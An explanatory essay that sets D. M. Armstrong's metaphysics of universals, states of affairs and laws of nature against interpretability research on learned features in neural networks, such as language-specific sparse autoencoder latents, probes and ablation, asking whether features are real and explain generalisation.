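# Armstrong's universals and the features of neural networks: are learned features real, and do they explain generalisation?

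## Universals, features and the argument to be tested

D. M. Armstrong (1926–2014), a philosopher at the University of Sydney, held that some properties are universals. A universal is a property or relation that is strictly the same in everything that has it. On Armstrong's view, if two electrons have the same charge, there is one charge that both have. He held that universals exist only in the things that have them, a position called immanent realism. He also held that laws of nature are connections between universals. Nominalists deny that anything is strictly identical across different things.

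Artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question. Their designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, report that networks contain "features", internal states that stand for things like the French language or the Golden Gate Bridge. They often write as though a feature were one thing that occurs across many inputs and networks, can be found by different methods, and explains how a network handles inputs that were not in its training data. Much of this resembles what Armstrong believed about universals, though it may be only a convenient way of talking.

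### Two tokens of one word

Armstrong (1989), in *Universals*, begins by printing the word "the" twice and asking how many words are shown. Both "two" and "one" are good answers. In the terms introduced by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, there are two tokens of one type. The distinction applies to almost anything, including swans, electrons and patches of colour. It also explains why it is ambiguous to say that two women wore the same dress.

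The puzzle lies in the word "same". The two tokens are separate particulars (individual things or events), with no ink in common. If "same" means identical, then something about them is identical. Armstrong once gave this argument some weight, but he had abandoned it by 1989 because of a distinction he took from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, between strict identity and identity in a "loose and popular sense". If *x* is strictly identical to *y*, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. In symbols, ∀P∀x∀y (x = y → (Px ↔ Py)). Loose identity does not obey this law. For example, two visitors at opposite ends of a zoo enclosure see the same elephant in the loose sense, although they see different parts of it, one the front and the other the backside.

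Realists about universals take sameness of type strictly, so if two things have the same mass, one mass is a constituent of both. Nominalists take it more loosely and treat two tokens of "the" as different parts of some wider unity, such as a class, a pattern of resemblances, or the things one predicate applies to. Some nominalists accept that properties exist but hold that each belongs to only one thing, so two red apples have two separate rednesses. Philosophers call these properties tropes.

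We can't tell which of these views is right from how people ordinarily speak, or from how they speak about networks. A researcher who reports that "the same feature" was active on two sentences may mean "same" in Butler's strict sense or his loose one. Sameness of type is also relative, as Armstrong shows with a second display, "the" and "a", which are different words but both grammatical articles. Likewise, a French sentence and a Spanish one are in different languages, but both are in Romance languages. Anyone who claims that a network treats two inputs alike therefore needs to specify in what respect.

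### Looking for French inside a network

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has an internal state for French. The model processes text in small pieces (engineers also call these "tokens", in a sense unrelated to Peirce's), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Say that a word in a French sentence produces (2, 3, 1) and its English counterpart produces (1, −0.5, 2).

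A direction is a fixed list of the same length, for example (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far an activation points that way, the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The French word scores 3.6 and the English word 0.2. If scores are high across French text and low elsewhere, the direction is a candidate for representing French. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this score as φᵀh(x), where h(x) is the activation on input x and φ is the direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction of this kind can represent a concept. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

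Researchers have two main ways of finding a direction. The first is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts labels, here "French" and "not French", from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with French, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A sufficiently flexible probe can even learn random labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels as a control and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first.

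The other way, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises the gap between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the second penalises the total strength of the active dictionary units z, called latents, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, the researcher looks for a latent that is active on French text.

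Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, carried out this search. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through three models, so that language was the main difference between the inputs, and read the activations with existing SAEs. For each latent, they took its average activation on one language and subtracted its average on the others. Some latents stood out clearly, such as latent 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which was high on Chinese and low on the other nine languages. The latents responded to context and not only to vocabulary. When a Spanish phrase preceded a French noun, the French latent's activation on that noun fell.

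These are still correlations. To learn whether the model depends on a direction, researchers change the activation, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. One such intervention, directional ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. In the three-number example, the researcher subtracts 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the French activation. That leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 1), whose score along the direction is zero. Deng and colleagues did this with the top two latents for each language and found that the model's text prediction worsened much more in the target language than in the others. *LangFIR* (2026) has a similar result for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in Polish, Chinese, Portuguese and German, using sentences that were not used to choose the directions.

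This is good evidence that these directions matter to how the models handle particular languages, but weaker evidence that there is a single French direction. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French latents together harmed the model's French more than the combined harm from removing each separately. In six layers, the second-ranked French latent was also among the top two for Spanish.

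Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which claims each kind of evidence can support. Their worked example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to French. A successful probe supports the claim that French can be decoded at some layer, and a successful ablation supports the claim that the ablation changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found *the* French mechanism, or that the effect will hold on unfamiliar kinds of French text.

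### Three things called a feature

So far the example has involved a property of texts, a direction in a model and a latent in an SAE. Interpretability papers call all three of them features.

| Sense of "feature" | In the French example | What has it, or where it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input property | Being in French | Texts | The text, whatever any network does with it |
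| State of the model | Scoring high along a certain direction | Activations on particular inputs | What the model learned |
| Latent | One unit of a learned dictionary | A particular SAE | The model, plus the SAE's size, training data and sparsity setting |

Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, traces the confusion between the first two senses to founding papers of the field. A 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues mostly treats features as parts of the model, connected by weights. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly treats them as properties of the input that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red, but elsewhere describes them as directions. Williams recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal item that represents something, and its *content*, which is what that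 item represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that the two call for different research. For example, researchers can ask whether a model represents the language of its input at all, or which part of the model represents it.

The third sense came in with SAEs. Deng and colleagues say they call each column of the SAE's decoder a "feature" for simplicity. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) more carefully defines a latent as a learned feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". The difference can show up in practice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that seems to represent "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell that word.

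Much of the dispute over whether features are real comes from switching between these senses. All French texts are in French, and a realist may say that they share a property. The activations they produce may not share one, since a model could process French legal prose and French text messages by different internal routes. Even if the activations do share a property, a given latent may not pick out that property, or may pick out others too, so each claim needs its own evidence. When one word covers all three, a result about latents is easily mistaken for a result about the model, and the latent seems real because the French language obviously is, though nobody has tested whether the latent is.

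Barez and colleagues define a feature in the second sense, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. Even within this sense, the forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* contrasts trying to find the basic units of the algorithm a network runs with the looser practice of calling something a feature if it represents a salient input property and researchers can manipulate it with sensible results. The French direction plausibly counts as a feature in the looser sense. The post's author knows of no definite examples in the stricter sense outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

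### The argument

Suppose that features, as states of a model, were universals much as Armstrong understood them, and that laws linked them to what the model does next. Then there would be a powerful argument for trusting interpretability findings on inputs that nobody has examined:

1. All instances of a feature share something strictly identical.
2. That shared thing is there whichever method researchers use to look for it.
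3. It recurs in other models.
4. Its presence necessitates an effect downstream, in later layers or in the output.
5. That link explains the model's success on new inputs.

Therefore, findings about a feature extend beyond the cases that researchers examined.

Applied to French, the argument is roughly that one and the same state is present whenever the model processes French. Probes and SAEs both find this state because it was already there, and other models have it too. Wherever it occurs, it causes the later layers to produce French continuations, which is why the model can handle a French sentence that no one has written before. If the argument is right, an ablation on a hundred sentences would tell us something about all French sentences.

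This argument is a reconstruction that joins Armstrong's metaphysics to claims from across the interpretability literature, and no single author defends all of it. The first premise applies his strict reading of sameness to activations, and the fourth uses his account of laws, on which a relation of necessitation, N(F,G), holds between universals F and G. The second premise has defenders closer to the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the entities in an explanation be real as far as anyone can tell. It supports this with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it posits did not exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that models contain basic features which SAEs of different sizes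 recover. The third premise is close to what Barez and colleagues call strong universality, the view that the internal representations of different models converge on a shared form. They find less support for it than for weak universality, the view that models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently.

The argument also differs from a thesis that Smith (2024) criticises in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The thesis is that every part of a network's computation consists of directions, each with a meaning that people can understand, so that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that many researchers would defend it outright but thinks they often assume it in their research plans, for instance when they plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each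 is safe. The five premises could hold for French even if much of the model could not be catalogued in this way. But people can rely on the premises without stating them, as they can with the thesis Smith criticises.

Someone who finds the package too strong can reject part of it, most easily the first premise. A nominalist can say, without appealing to strict identity, that the activations on French text resemble one another closely enough for the later layers to process them alike. Resemblance also has the advantage of coming in degrees, whereas strict identity either holds or does not. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) measures the correspondence between latents from separately trained SAEs as a matter of degree.

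Premise 3 is also unnecessary if the aim is to understand or monitor one model. Armstrong distinguishes pure types from impure ones, though he did not apply the distinction to networks. Being an electron is a pure type because it involves no particular thing, while being an Australian is an impure type because it involves one particular continent. A direction defined by its coordinates in one trained network looks more like an impure type. Only a claim about features across models needs something like a pure type.

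We can weaken the fourth premise from necessitation to ordinary causal influence, meaning that changing the state usually changes the output under conditions the researcher can list. Experiments such as those of Deng and colleagues bear directly on this weaker claim.

Premise 2 is harder to give up, but there are two ways to do it. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They compare networks with organisms, which biologists study as cells, as organs and as members of ecosystems without having to call any one level the real one. On this view, different methods may find different features, all grounded in the model's causal structure. An instrumentalist goes further and asks only that a feature help with prediction and control, leaving open whether it corresponds to anything the model computes with. Joshi and colleagues observe that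 interpretability researchers often implicitly claim to have described the model truly when they have shown only that their features are useful in this way. The instrumentalist position is consistent, but if a pattern might be an artefact of the method of study, its past usefulness is a poor reason to expect the model to follow it on new inputs.

The argument needs some version of premise 5, because the conclusion is about unexamined cases and no other premise covers them. That version need not mention laws or universals. A researcher could hold that the French state is stable across many kinds of French text, that it influences the output in all the kinds tested, and that a new sentence is probably similar enough for the same to happen. This supports a prediction about the new sentence only to the extent that the tests covered similar text.

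## Armstrong's account of universals

The argument about features assumes that all instances of a feature share something strictly identical. Armstrong thought that different things do sometimes share such a constituent, a universal, but that most words that apply to many things do not name one. Someone who accepts his whole theory therefore still has to ask whether any particular feature is one of the few properties that are universals.

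### Universals without a Platonic heaven

The best-known form of realism comes from Plato, who apparently held that a universal can exist even if nothing ever has it. Such a universal would be outside space and time, so Platonists need a separate realm for it, and it is then natural to put all the other universals there too. A round thing would then be round because of its relation to something outside the world. Armstrong was a naturalist, in the sense that he thought the world of space and time was the only one, and he wanted a thing's properties to be in the thing.

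He therefore adopted the Principle of Instantiation, according to which every property belongs to some particular and every relation holds between some particulars. Meinertsen, in *Immanent Realism and States of Affairs*, quotes the 1978 version: for each *n*-place universal U, there exist at least *n* particulars such that they are U. These particulars can exist at any time, past, present or future. An exact mass is still a universal if the last object that had it broke up a billion years ago, or if the only object that will ever have it does not exist yet.

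Many philosophers find this too strict. Suppose someone describes an elaborate wallpaper pattern that nobody ever draws or prints. No law of nature prevented anyone from printing it, so one might say that the pattern exists and merely lacks instances. Armstrong replies that we don't reason this way about particulars. France could have had a king today, but nobody concludes that the present king of France exists. He also rejects the argument that "unicorn" must correspond to a universal because it has a meaning. A general word can be meaningful without standing for something in the way that "Fido" stands for a dog. He suggests that we may arrive at the idea of a perfect circle by extrapolating from imperfect ones, and that perfect circles could simply be useful fictions.

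This does not refute Platonism, but it supports the claim that the Platonist has the burden of proof, because hardly anyone doubts that there is a world of space and time, whereas the second realm is a hypothesis.

### States of affairs

Suppose a grain of dust has a certain electric charge. The grain could have existed without that charge, and the charge could have existed in other things. An inventory of the world that lists only the grain and the charge therefore leaves out the fact that this grain has this charge. Armstrong calls this fact a state of affairs. His argument relies on his truthmaker principle, that something in the world makes each contingent truth true. He thought the principle fairly obvious but admitted that he did not know how to argue for it, and some metaphysicians he respected rejected it.

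Armstrong calls universals constituents of states of affairs rather than parts, because a given collection of parts adds up to at most one whole, while the same constituents can form more than one state of affairs. For example, Anna's loving Ben and Ben's loving Anna are two states of affairs, since either could hold without the other, but both have exactly the same constituents, namely Anna, Ben and the relation of loving.

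Armstrong later proposed that the whole world consists of states of affairs, and that neither particulars nor universals exist outside them. In *A world of states of affairs*, Armstrong (1996) warns that other philosophers often use the phrase for merely possible facts, whereas all of his states of affairs exist. The proposal rules out "bare" particulars, which have no properties, just as the Principle of Instantiation rules out properties that nothing has.

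To explain why the grain and its charge must always come together, Armstrong adopts the philosopher David Seargent's proposal that universals are *ways*. A property is a way a thing is, and a relation is a way things stand to one another. If the grain and its charge were separate items with a link between them, it would be hard to see why neither could exist alone. But an electron's mass is a way the electron is, and there is little temptation to think that a way of being could exist when nothing is that way. This makes the Principle of Instantiation look less arbitrary, although it does not show that ways are universals. A believer in tropes can equally say that each electron has its own particular way of being charged.

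If universals are in the things that have them, and two electrons share the charge *e*, then *e* is wholly present in two places. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) accepts that this offends intuition but does not think it is a serious objection, because we formed the intuition by dealing with particulars. Two particulars that are each wholly in the same place as a third are in the same place as each other. Universals, if there are any, do not follow this rule. In his example, being silver and being round are together in a silver coin, and being golden and being round are together in a gold coin, but being silver and being golden are never together.

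E. J. Lowe, whose objection Meinertsen discusses, argued that if the same shade of red is located exactly where one flower is, and also exactly where another is, the two flowers ought to be in the same place. The usual reply is that Lowe has applied the logic of particulars to universals. Lowe called this reply "unsupported dogma" and answered that nobody had explained how something could really be in space and yet behave so differently from particulars.

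Armstrong himself responds by questioning whether we should speak of universals as having locations. Such talk never worked well for relations. If one event precedes another, the relation of preceding does not seem to be in the first event, in the second, or in the two combined. He says that space-time is a vast conjunction of states of affairs, and that universals are "in" it because they help to make it up, not as things are in a box. This removes the picture that Lowe's objection depends on, but only if someone can explain how space-time is built from states of affairs. Armstrong describes that as an enormous undertaking and does not attempt it.

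### Why there are few universals

A predicate is an expression, such as "is round" or "is owned by Fred", that can be true of things. Armstrong denies that each predicate has its own universal. On his view, we cannot find out what universals there are by consulting a dictionary, because the same word can apply to different things in virtue of different facts about them. In the introduction to his two-volume work of 1978, reprinted in Corazzon's *Selected bibliography of David Malet Armstrong*, he calls the identification of universals with the meanings of words a disaster for the subject. He leaves the question of what universals there are to "total science", meaning the whole of enquiry, and calls his position a posteriori realism because the answer depends on what that enquiry finds. He concedes that his reasons for the position are mostly a priori.

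His provisional list comes from physics and includes mass, charge, extension, duration, space-time interval, and spatiotemporal and causal relations. He thought there were scientific reasons to regard physics as the fundamental science, but he presents this approach as an attempt to combine universals with physicalism and allows that "others may have other ideas". His theory of universals does not require physicalism, which matters for neural networks because their learned states appear in no inventory of physics. On Armstrong's own version, those states could be universals only if they were complex properties built up from physical ones. Someone who kept his theory of universals but dropped the physicalism could let other sciences contribute to the list.

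Physics supplies candidates for universals, but that leaves open which combinations of universals are themselves universals. In Armstrong's example, C is an exact charge and M is an exact mass, and both are assumed to be universals. One object has C but not M, and another has M but not C. The predicate "has C or M" is true of both, but is there a universal of being C-or-M?

Armstrong gives two reasons for denying that C-or-M is a universal. First, a universal is supposed to be identical in all its instances, and nothing about these two objects is identical just because both are C-or-M. Second, a thing's universals give it causal powers. Mass lets it tip a balance, and charge lets it repel things with like charge. An object with charge C already has all the powers that C confers, and being C-or-M adds nothing to them.

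Negative properties fail in the same way. There is no reason to think that all things lacking charge C have anything in common, since they include objects of every other kind. Absences also don't seem to cause anything. We do say that lack of water caused someone's death, but Armstrong cites the philosopher Michael Tooley's point that we are reluctant to say that lack of poison causes us to stay alive. In both cases, things would have gone differently if the missing substance had been there. Armstrong thinks a full account of the actual causes would mention only what was present.

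The causal reason is the weaker of the two. Armstrong doubts that the connection between universals and powers is necessary, and Oliver (1996), in *The Metaphysics of Properties*, attacks the more general principle that we should believe only in things that make a causal difference. A defender of the principle might say that things with no effects explain nothing, but Oliver asks why everything that exists should have to take part in causal explanations. The defender might instead say that we could never have evidence of such things, but this relies on a causal theory of knowledge that nobody has made work for all kinds of knowledge. Even if Oliver is right, C-or-M would still fail the identity test.

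Conjunctions pass both tests. Everything that is C-and-M has the same pair of universals, and having both gives a thing different powers from having only one. These powers may even exceed the sum of what each universal would confer alone, just as two drugs taken together can do more than the sum of their separate effects. Armstrong's Principle of Instantiation also requires that something, at some time, has both universals at once. Lewis explains that Armstrong counts C-and-M as a universal in addition to C and M because the world might be infinitely complex. If it is, there may be no simplest universals, and a theory that excluded all complex ones would have too few.

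Structural properties are more complex, and are the most relevant to a pattern of activity in a network. If *a* has property P, *b* has property Q, and *a* stands in relation R to *b*, then the whole made up of *a* and *b* has a structural property, which Armstrong writes as P-R-Q. Having the pattern of a certain flag is an example, since it requires differently coloured regions in a definite arrangement. Two flags share the structural universal only if their parts have the same properties and stand in the same relations. Sharing a name or having the same effect on an observer isn't enough.

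### Games and horses

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the most famous case against looking for a shared property behind every general word. He asked his readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and so on, and see whether they all have something in common. Some involve competition, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall competes with nobody. Some call for skill and others for luck. He found a network of overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family.

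Armstrong agrees that there is probably no universal of being a game. He denies that this tells against universals, and gives a simplified model in which each letter from F to N is a genuine universal (he skips I):

| Game | Its universals |
|---|---|
| *a* | F, G, H, J |
| *b* | G, H, J, K |
| *c* | H, J, K, L |
| *d* | J, K, L, M |
| *e* | K, L, M, N |

Neighbouring games share three universals out of four. The overlap with *a* shrinks from three to two to one down the list, and *e* has nothing in common with *a*. No letter appears in every row, although J and K each appear in four of the five. Someone who examined only *a* to *d* would wrongly conclude that J was what made something a game, since *e* lacks J. So the family resemblance is real, and it consists entirely of strict identities between some members and others.

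Armstrong acknowledges later in the same chapter that the model is still too simple. Real games also resemble one another by having properties that are similar but not identical, such as slightly different shapes, so he needs a separate account of what makes properties similar.

Armstrong expects most everyday types to turn out like games. "Red" and "horse" are rough classifications that are good enough for ordinary purposes and usually not false, but each probably covers a family of universals, which may not be closely related. Generalisations about horses can still be mostly true, but he denies that it follows that there is a single thing all horses share. The same caution would apply to a researcher who labels a state of a network "French" because it is active on most French text, since the label is a predicate and the examples it fits might be related in the way games *a* to *e* are.

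### Sameness without universals

Armstrong takes two nominalist theories seriously. The older one, resemblance nominalism, says that things belong to a type because they resemble one another, and that resemblance needs no further analysis. Armstrong describes the version developed by the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price, which starts with a few standard examples of each type. For red, these might be a particular tomato, brick and British postbox. Anything else is red if it resembles each of them at least as closely as they resemble one another. A blue brick closely resembles the red brick, but it does not resemble the tomato and the postbox closely enough, so it does not count as red. The theory also handles vague boundaries well, because resemblance comes in degrees.

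A traditional objection to resemblance nominalism is that a thing could be red even if it were alone in the universe and had nothing to resemble. Armstrong once relied on this objection, but by 1989 he thought there was a good reply to it. Each thing has its own particular nature, and its resemblances follow from that nature, so a solitary thing can have the nature without the resemblances. He still found the theory too coarse. A red traffic light resembles tomatoes in colour and coins in shape, and it is natural to say that two different properties of the light account for these resemblances. A resemblance nominalist who admits no properties can explain both only by appealing to the light's single, undivided nature.

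Trope theory supplies the missing structure. On this theory, the light has its own redness and roundness, which resemble those of other things. Exact resemblance has the same formal properties as identity. If *x* exactly resembles *y*, then *y* exactly resembles *x*, and if *y* also exactly resembles *z*, then so does *x*. It therefore sorts all tropes into classes that don't overlap, and each class can stand in for one universal. Where the realist has a universal charge *e*, the trope theorist has a class of exactly similar *e*-tropes, and the two theories agree about every case. Armstrong says that this delivers nearly everything universals do, "paradise on the cheap", and ranks trope theory a close second to his own.

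Armstrong has two reasons for not ranking trope theory first. If two electrons have exactly similar charge tropes, it seems the tropes could have been swapped, but the swap would change nothing. If the electrons share one universal, there is nothing to swap. He calls this a minor difficulty. More seriously, a trope theorist has to accept the rules of exact resemblance as basic facts, whereas a realist can derive them. If resembling exactly means having the same properties, then exact resemblance is symmetrical and transitive because identity is.

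The realist faces a similar problem, however, because universals also resemble one another. A mass of five kilograms, for example, is more like a mass of four than a mass of one. Armstrong tries to explain this through structure. Anything with a mass of five kilograms divides into a four-kilogram part and a one-kilogram part, so the property of being five kilograms has the property of being four kilograms as a constituent, and the closeness of the two masses reflects how much they share. He hopes to treat colours and sounds similarly, assuming that science will reveal hidden complexity in them. He admits that the programme faces formidable difficulties and that much depends on it. If it fails for even some properties, the realist must also accept unexplained resemblance, which greatly weakens the main argument for preferring universals to tropes.

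Lewis offers a third option by redefining "property". He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, and the class can include things that exist only in other possible worlds. Any two objects therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing one does not by itself make them similar. These properties are useful for giving the meanings of words, including words like "humility" for which there is probably no universal. To explain resemblance and causal powers, Lewis picks out an elite minority that he calls natural properties.

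Naturalness comes in degrees. In the simplest version, a property is perfectly natural if all and only the things that have it share a single universal. Being metallic does not meet this standard, but it can still be fairly natural, because every metallic thing has at least one of a family of closely related universals. Armstrong's "horse" and a network's response to French could presumably fall on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes that Lewis's scale has a top, where all perfectly natural properties are equally natural.

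Lewis does not think we need universals to draw the distinction. A nominalist could take it as a basic fact that some classes are more natural than others, or define naturalness by a rather complicated resemblance relation. He finds no decisive reason to choose one of these options over the others and suspends judgement about universals. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* goes further and proposes revised versions of Lewis's theories that do without perfectly natural properties.

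### Do universals explain sameness?

Armstrong's original argument for universals was the One over Many, which starts from the fact that different things can be of the same type. This is a "Moorean fact", after G. E. Moore, one that no philosophical theory could give us good reason to deny. Any serious philosophy must therefore give some account of it, and Armstrong compared it to a compulsory exam question. He thought universals were the best answer.

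Lewis agrees that the question is compulsory but points out that there are three ways to account for a fact: deny it, analyse it, or accept it as basic. Denial fails if the fact is Moorean. Armstrong analyses the fact by saying that the two things share a universal. A nominalist who says that two donkeys simply resemble each other, without further analysis, has answered the question by accepting the fact as basic. Lewis adds that Armstrong also accepts something as basic, one step later. Armstrong says that an electron has, or "instantiates", the universal of unit charge, but he does not analyse "instantiates", and he has good reason not to. If instantiation were another universal, something would have to connect it to the electron and the charge, and the same problem would recur without end.

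Both sides, then, leave something unexplained, and the One over Many alone cannot settle which has made the better choice, because that depends on what else universals can do.

Tugby, in *Mirage Realism Revisited*, argues that Armstrong's later work left him in a worse position. The early theory seemed to explain sameness by composition. Just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom combine to form a water molecule, *a* and the universal F seemed to combine to make *a* F. But *a* and F can both exist without *a* being F, and in his 1997 book, *A World of States of Affairs*, Armstrong concluded that states of affairs "come first". He now took a universal to be what is left of a state of affairs once we remove the particulars in thought. Meinertsen quotes Armstrong's description of a universal as a "gutted state of affairs" and objects that the bricks of a wall are not abstractions from the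 wall.

According to Tugby, this reverses the explanation. In metaphysics, we normally explain the dependent thing by what it depends on. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does. If universals depend on states of affairs, they can't explain why those states of affairs obtain, and Armstrong is left treating the fact that *a* is F as basic, as his critic Michael Devitt had told him to do in 1980.

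A defender could reply that the universal is meant to explain the likeness between two states of affairs, and that a common constituent might explain this without having produced either of them. That seems right, but it makes the universal look more like a description of the likeness than a source of it, and a class of exactly similar tropes would describe the likeness just as well.

Armstrong changed his mind again in 2004 and proposed that a particular and its universal partly overlap, as two terraced houses share a wall. Tugby replies that each particular would then overlap with a different part of the universal, and Armstrong would need to explain what makes these parts of one thing. Armstrong had raised the same difficulty against one reading of Plato in 1978. Tugby himself returns to Plato. If universals exist independently and states of affairs depend on them, then universals can explain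 states of affairs. But this view brings back the second realm that Armstrong built his theory to avoid, and it must still explain how anything in space and time could depend on that realm.

Armstrong came to rely less on the One over Many argument. Tugby observes that Armstrong says surprisingly little about it in his 1997 and 2004 books and argues for universals on other grounds, including the need for truthmakers and laws of nature.

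## Laws of nature as necessitation between universals

Armstrong's account of laws gave him another reason to believe in universals. It also lies behind the fourth premise of the argument about features, that a feature's presence necessitates an effect. The account is easiest to approach through two sentences that philosophers of science often compare:

- Every sphere made of gold is under a mile wide.
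- Every sphere made of uranium is under a mile wide.

Both are probably true, but for different reasons. The Earth does not contain enough gold for a larger sphere, and perhaps no planet does, although nothing in physics forbids such a sphere. Uranium has a critical mass, above which a runaway chain reaction starts, and a mile-wide sphere would be far above it. So the uranium sentence seems to state a law, or at least to follow from laws, while the gold sentence is true by accident.

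The two sentences have the same grammar and use the same kinds of words. Van Fraassen (1989) points out in *Laws and Symmetry* that neither their form nor their generality can explain why only one is a law. This is a problem for the simplest theory of laws, which Armstrong calls the Naive Regularity theory in *What is a Law of Nature?*. On that theory, a law is any generalisation that is contingent, is true everywhere and always, and makes no reference to particular things or places. The gold sentence meets all these conditions.

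### A relation between universals

In the late 1970s Fred Dretske, Michael Tooley and Armstrong all proposed that universals make the difference. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, then a relation of necessitation, N, holds between the universal F and the universal G. Armstrong writes this as N(F,G) and makes three claims about it:

1. N(F,G) is contingent. The same two universals could have existed without this connection.
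2. N(F,G) entails that all Fs are Gs, or ∀x(Fx → Gx).
3. The entailment does not run the other way. All Fs could be Gs without N(F,G).

On this account, being a uranium sphere necessitates being less than a mile across, but being a gold sphere does not. The example is simplified, because the limit on uranium presumably follows from deeper laws. Armstrong doubted that many real laws have the form "Fs are Gs". He thought the laws of subatomic physics were likely probabilistic and related quantities to one another, but he used the simple form because it makes the philosophical problems easier to see.

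One of the theory's three main attractions is that it seems to explain regularities. A regularity theorist can explain why all the observed Fs have been Gs only by saying that all Fs are Gs. This partly explains the observations by themselves, because the observed Fs are among all the Fs. Armstrong can instead appeal to N(F,G), which is a further fact beyond the regularity.

The theory may also make sense of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Even if all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket are silver, it does not follow that a nickel would have been silver if he had put it there. But silver melts at 960.5°C, so a silver spoon that nobody ever heats would have melted if heated to that temperature. A connection between being silver and melting at 960.5°C could apply to the unheated spoon, which a record of what actually melted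 leaves out.

The third attraction is a justification for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hildebrand, in *Platonic Laws of Nature*, notes that the second and third attractions seem to depend on the first. If a law cannot explain observed cases, it is hard to see how it could support any conclusions about unobserved ones, or about cases that never happen.

In *The Nature of Laws*, Tooley (1977) argued that some laws could not be true without facts about universals. Imagine a world with ten types of fundamental particle, and therefore 55 possible types of two-particle interaction. Physicists have discovered separate laws for 54 of them. The remaining type involves X and Y particles, which are distributed so that they never meet. There could still be a law that they would produce an event of type P if they met, or a law that they would produce one of type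 Q, and nothing that ever happens to any particle settles which law holds. Tooley concluded that a relation between universals must settle it.

Tooley also asks what evidence would suggest that a generalisation is a law. Suppose that all the fruit in Smith's garden are apples. We would normally call this an accident, but we might think it was a law if bananas became apples as they crossed the boundary, oranges became elephants, and an irresistible force kept pears out. The generalisation about Smith's garden would then keep holding when it conflicted with other well-supported generalisations.

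Suppose that every P observed so far has been R and every Q has lacked R, and that we then find an object that is both P and Q. Before we check it for R, let *m* be the probability that the first generalisation is a law and *n* the probability that the second is. If the object turns out to be R, the second generalisation is false, and Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the first is a law from *m* to at least *m*/(1 − *n*). If *m* and *n* are both 0.4, it rises to at least 2/3. But the same arithmetic applies to the hypothesis that the first generalisation is merely true, so passing such a test does not show that N is responsible.

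### Laws as the best summary

The main rival account does without N. David Lewis, developing an idea from J. S. Mill and Frank Ramsey, starts with all the true deductive systems, each made up of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Some systems are stronger than others, meaning that they contain more information about the world, and some are simpler. A system that included every truth as an axiom would be very strong but far too complicated, while one whose only axiom was 2 + 2 = 4 would be simple but contain almost no information. According to Lewis, the laws of nature are the generalisations that belong to every system with the best combination of simplicity and strength.

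The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* applies this to the spheres. Quantum theory is a good candidate for the best system, and together with facts about uranium it plausibly entails that no uranium sphere is a mile wide. The claim that no gold sphere is a mile wide would probably need its own axiom, which would complicate the system and add little of interest. Philosophers call such views Humean, after David Hume, because they posit no necessary connections in nature. On Lewis's view, the world is just a vast arrangement of particular facts, and the laws summarise it.

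Tooley thought his particles refuted this approach, since a summary of everything that happens in their world would not settle how X and Y particles would interact. Humeans reply that he has not described two genuine possibilities, because worlds with the same particular facts have the same laws. They argue that the example seems to show otherwise only to someone who already thinks that laws govern events from outside, which they deny.

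Another objection is that Lewis's best-system account makes laws depend on minds. The standards for simplicity, strength and a good balance between them may depend on our abilities and interests. If creatures with different minds would rightly choose a different system, it is hard to regard the laws as something we discover. Armstrong, one of several philosophers who criticised the account, assumes that laws exist independently of the minds that try to grasp them. His theory avoids the problem, provided that N does not depend on minds.

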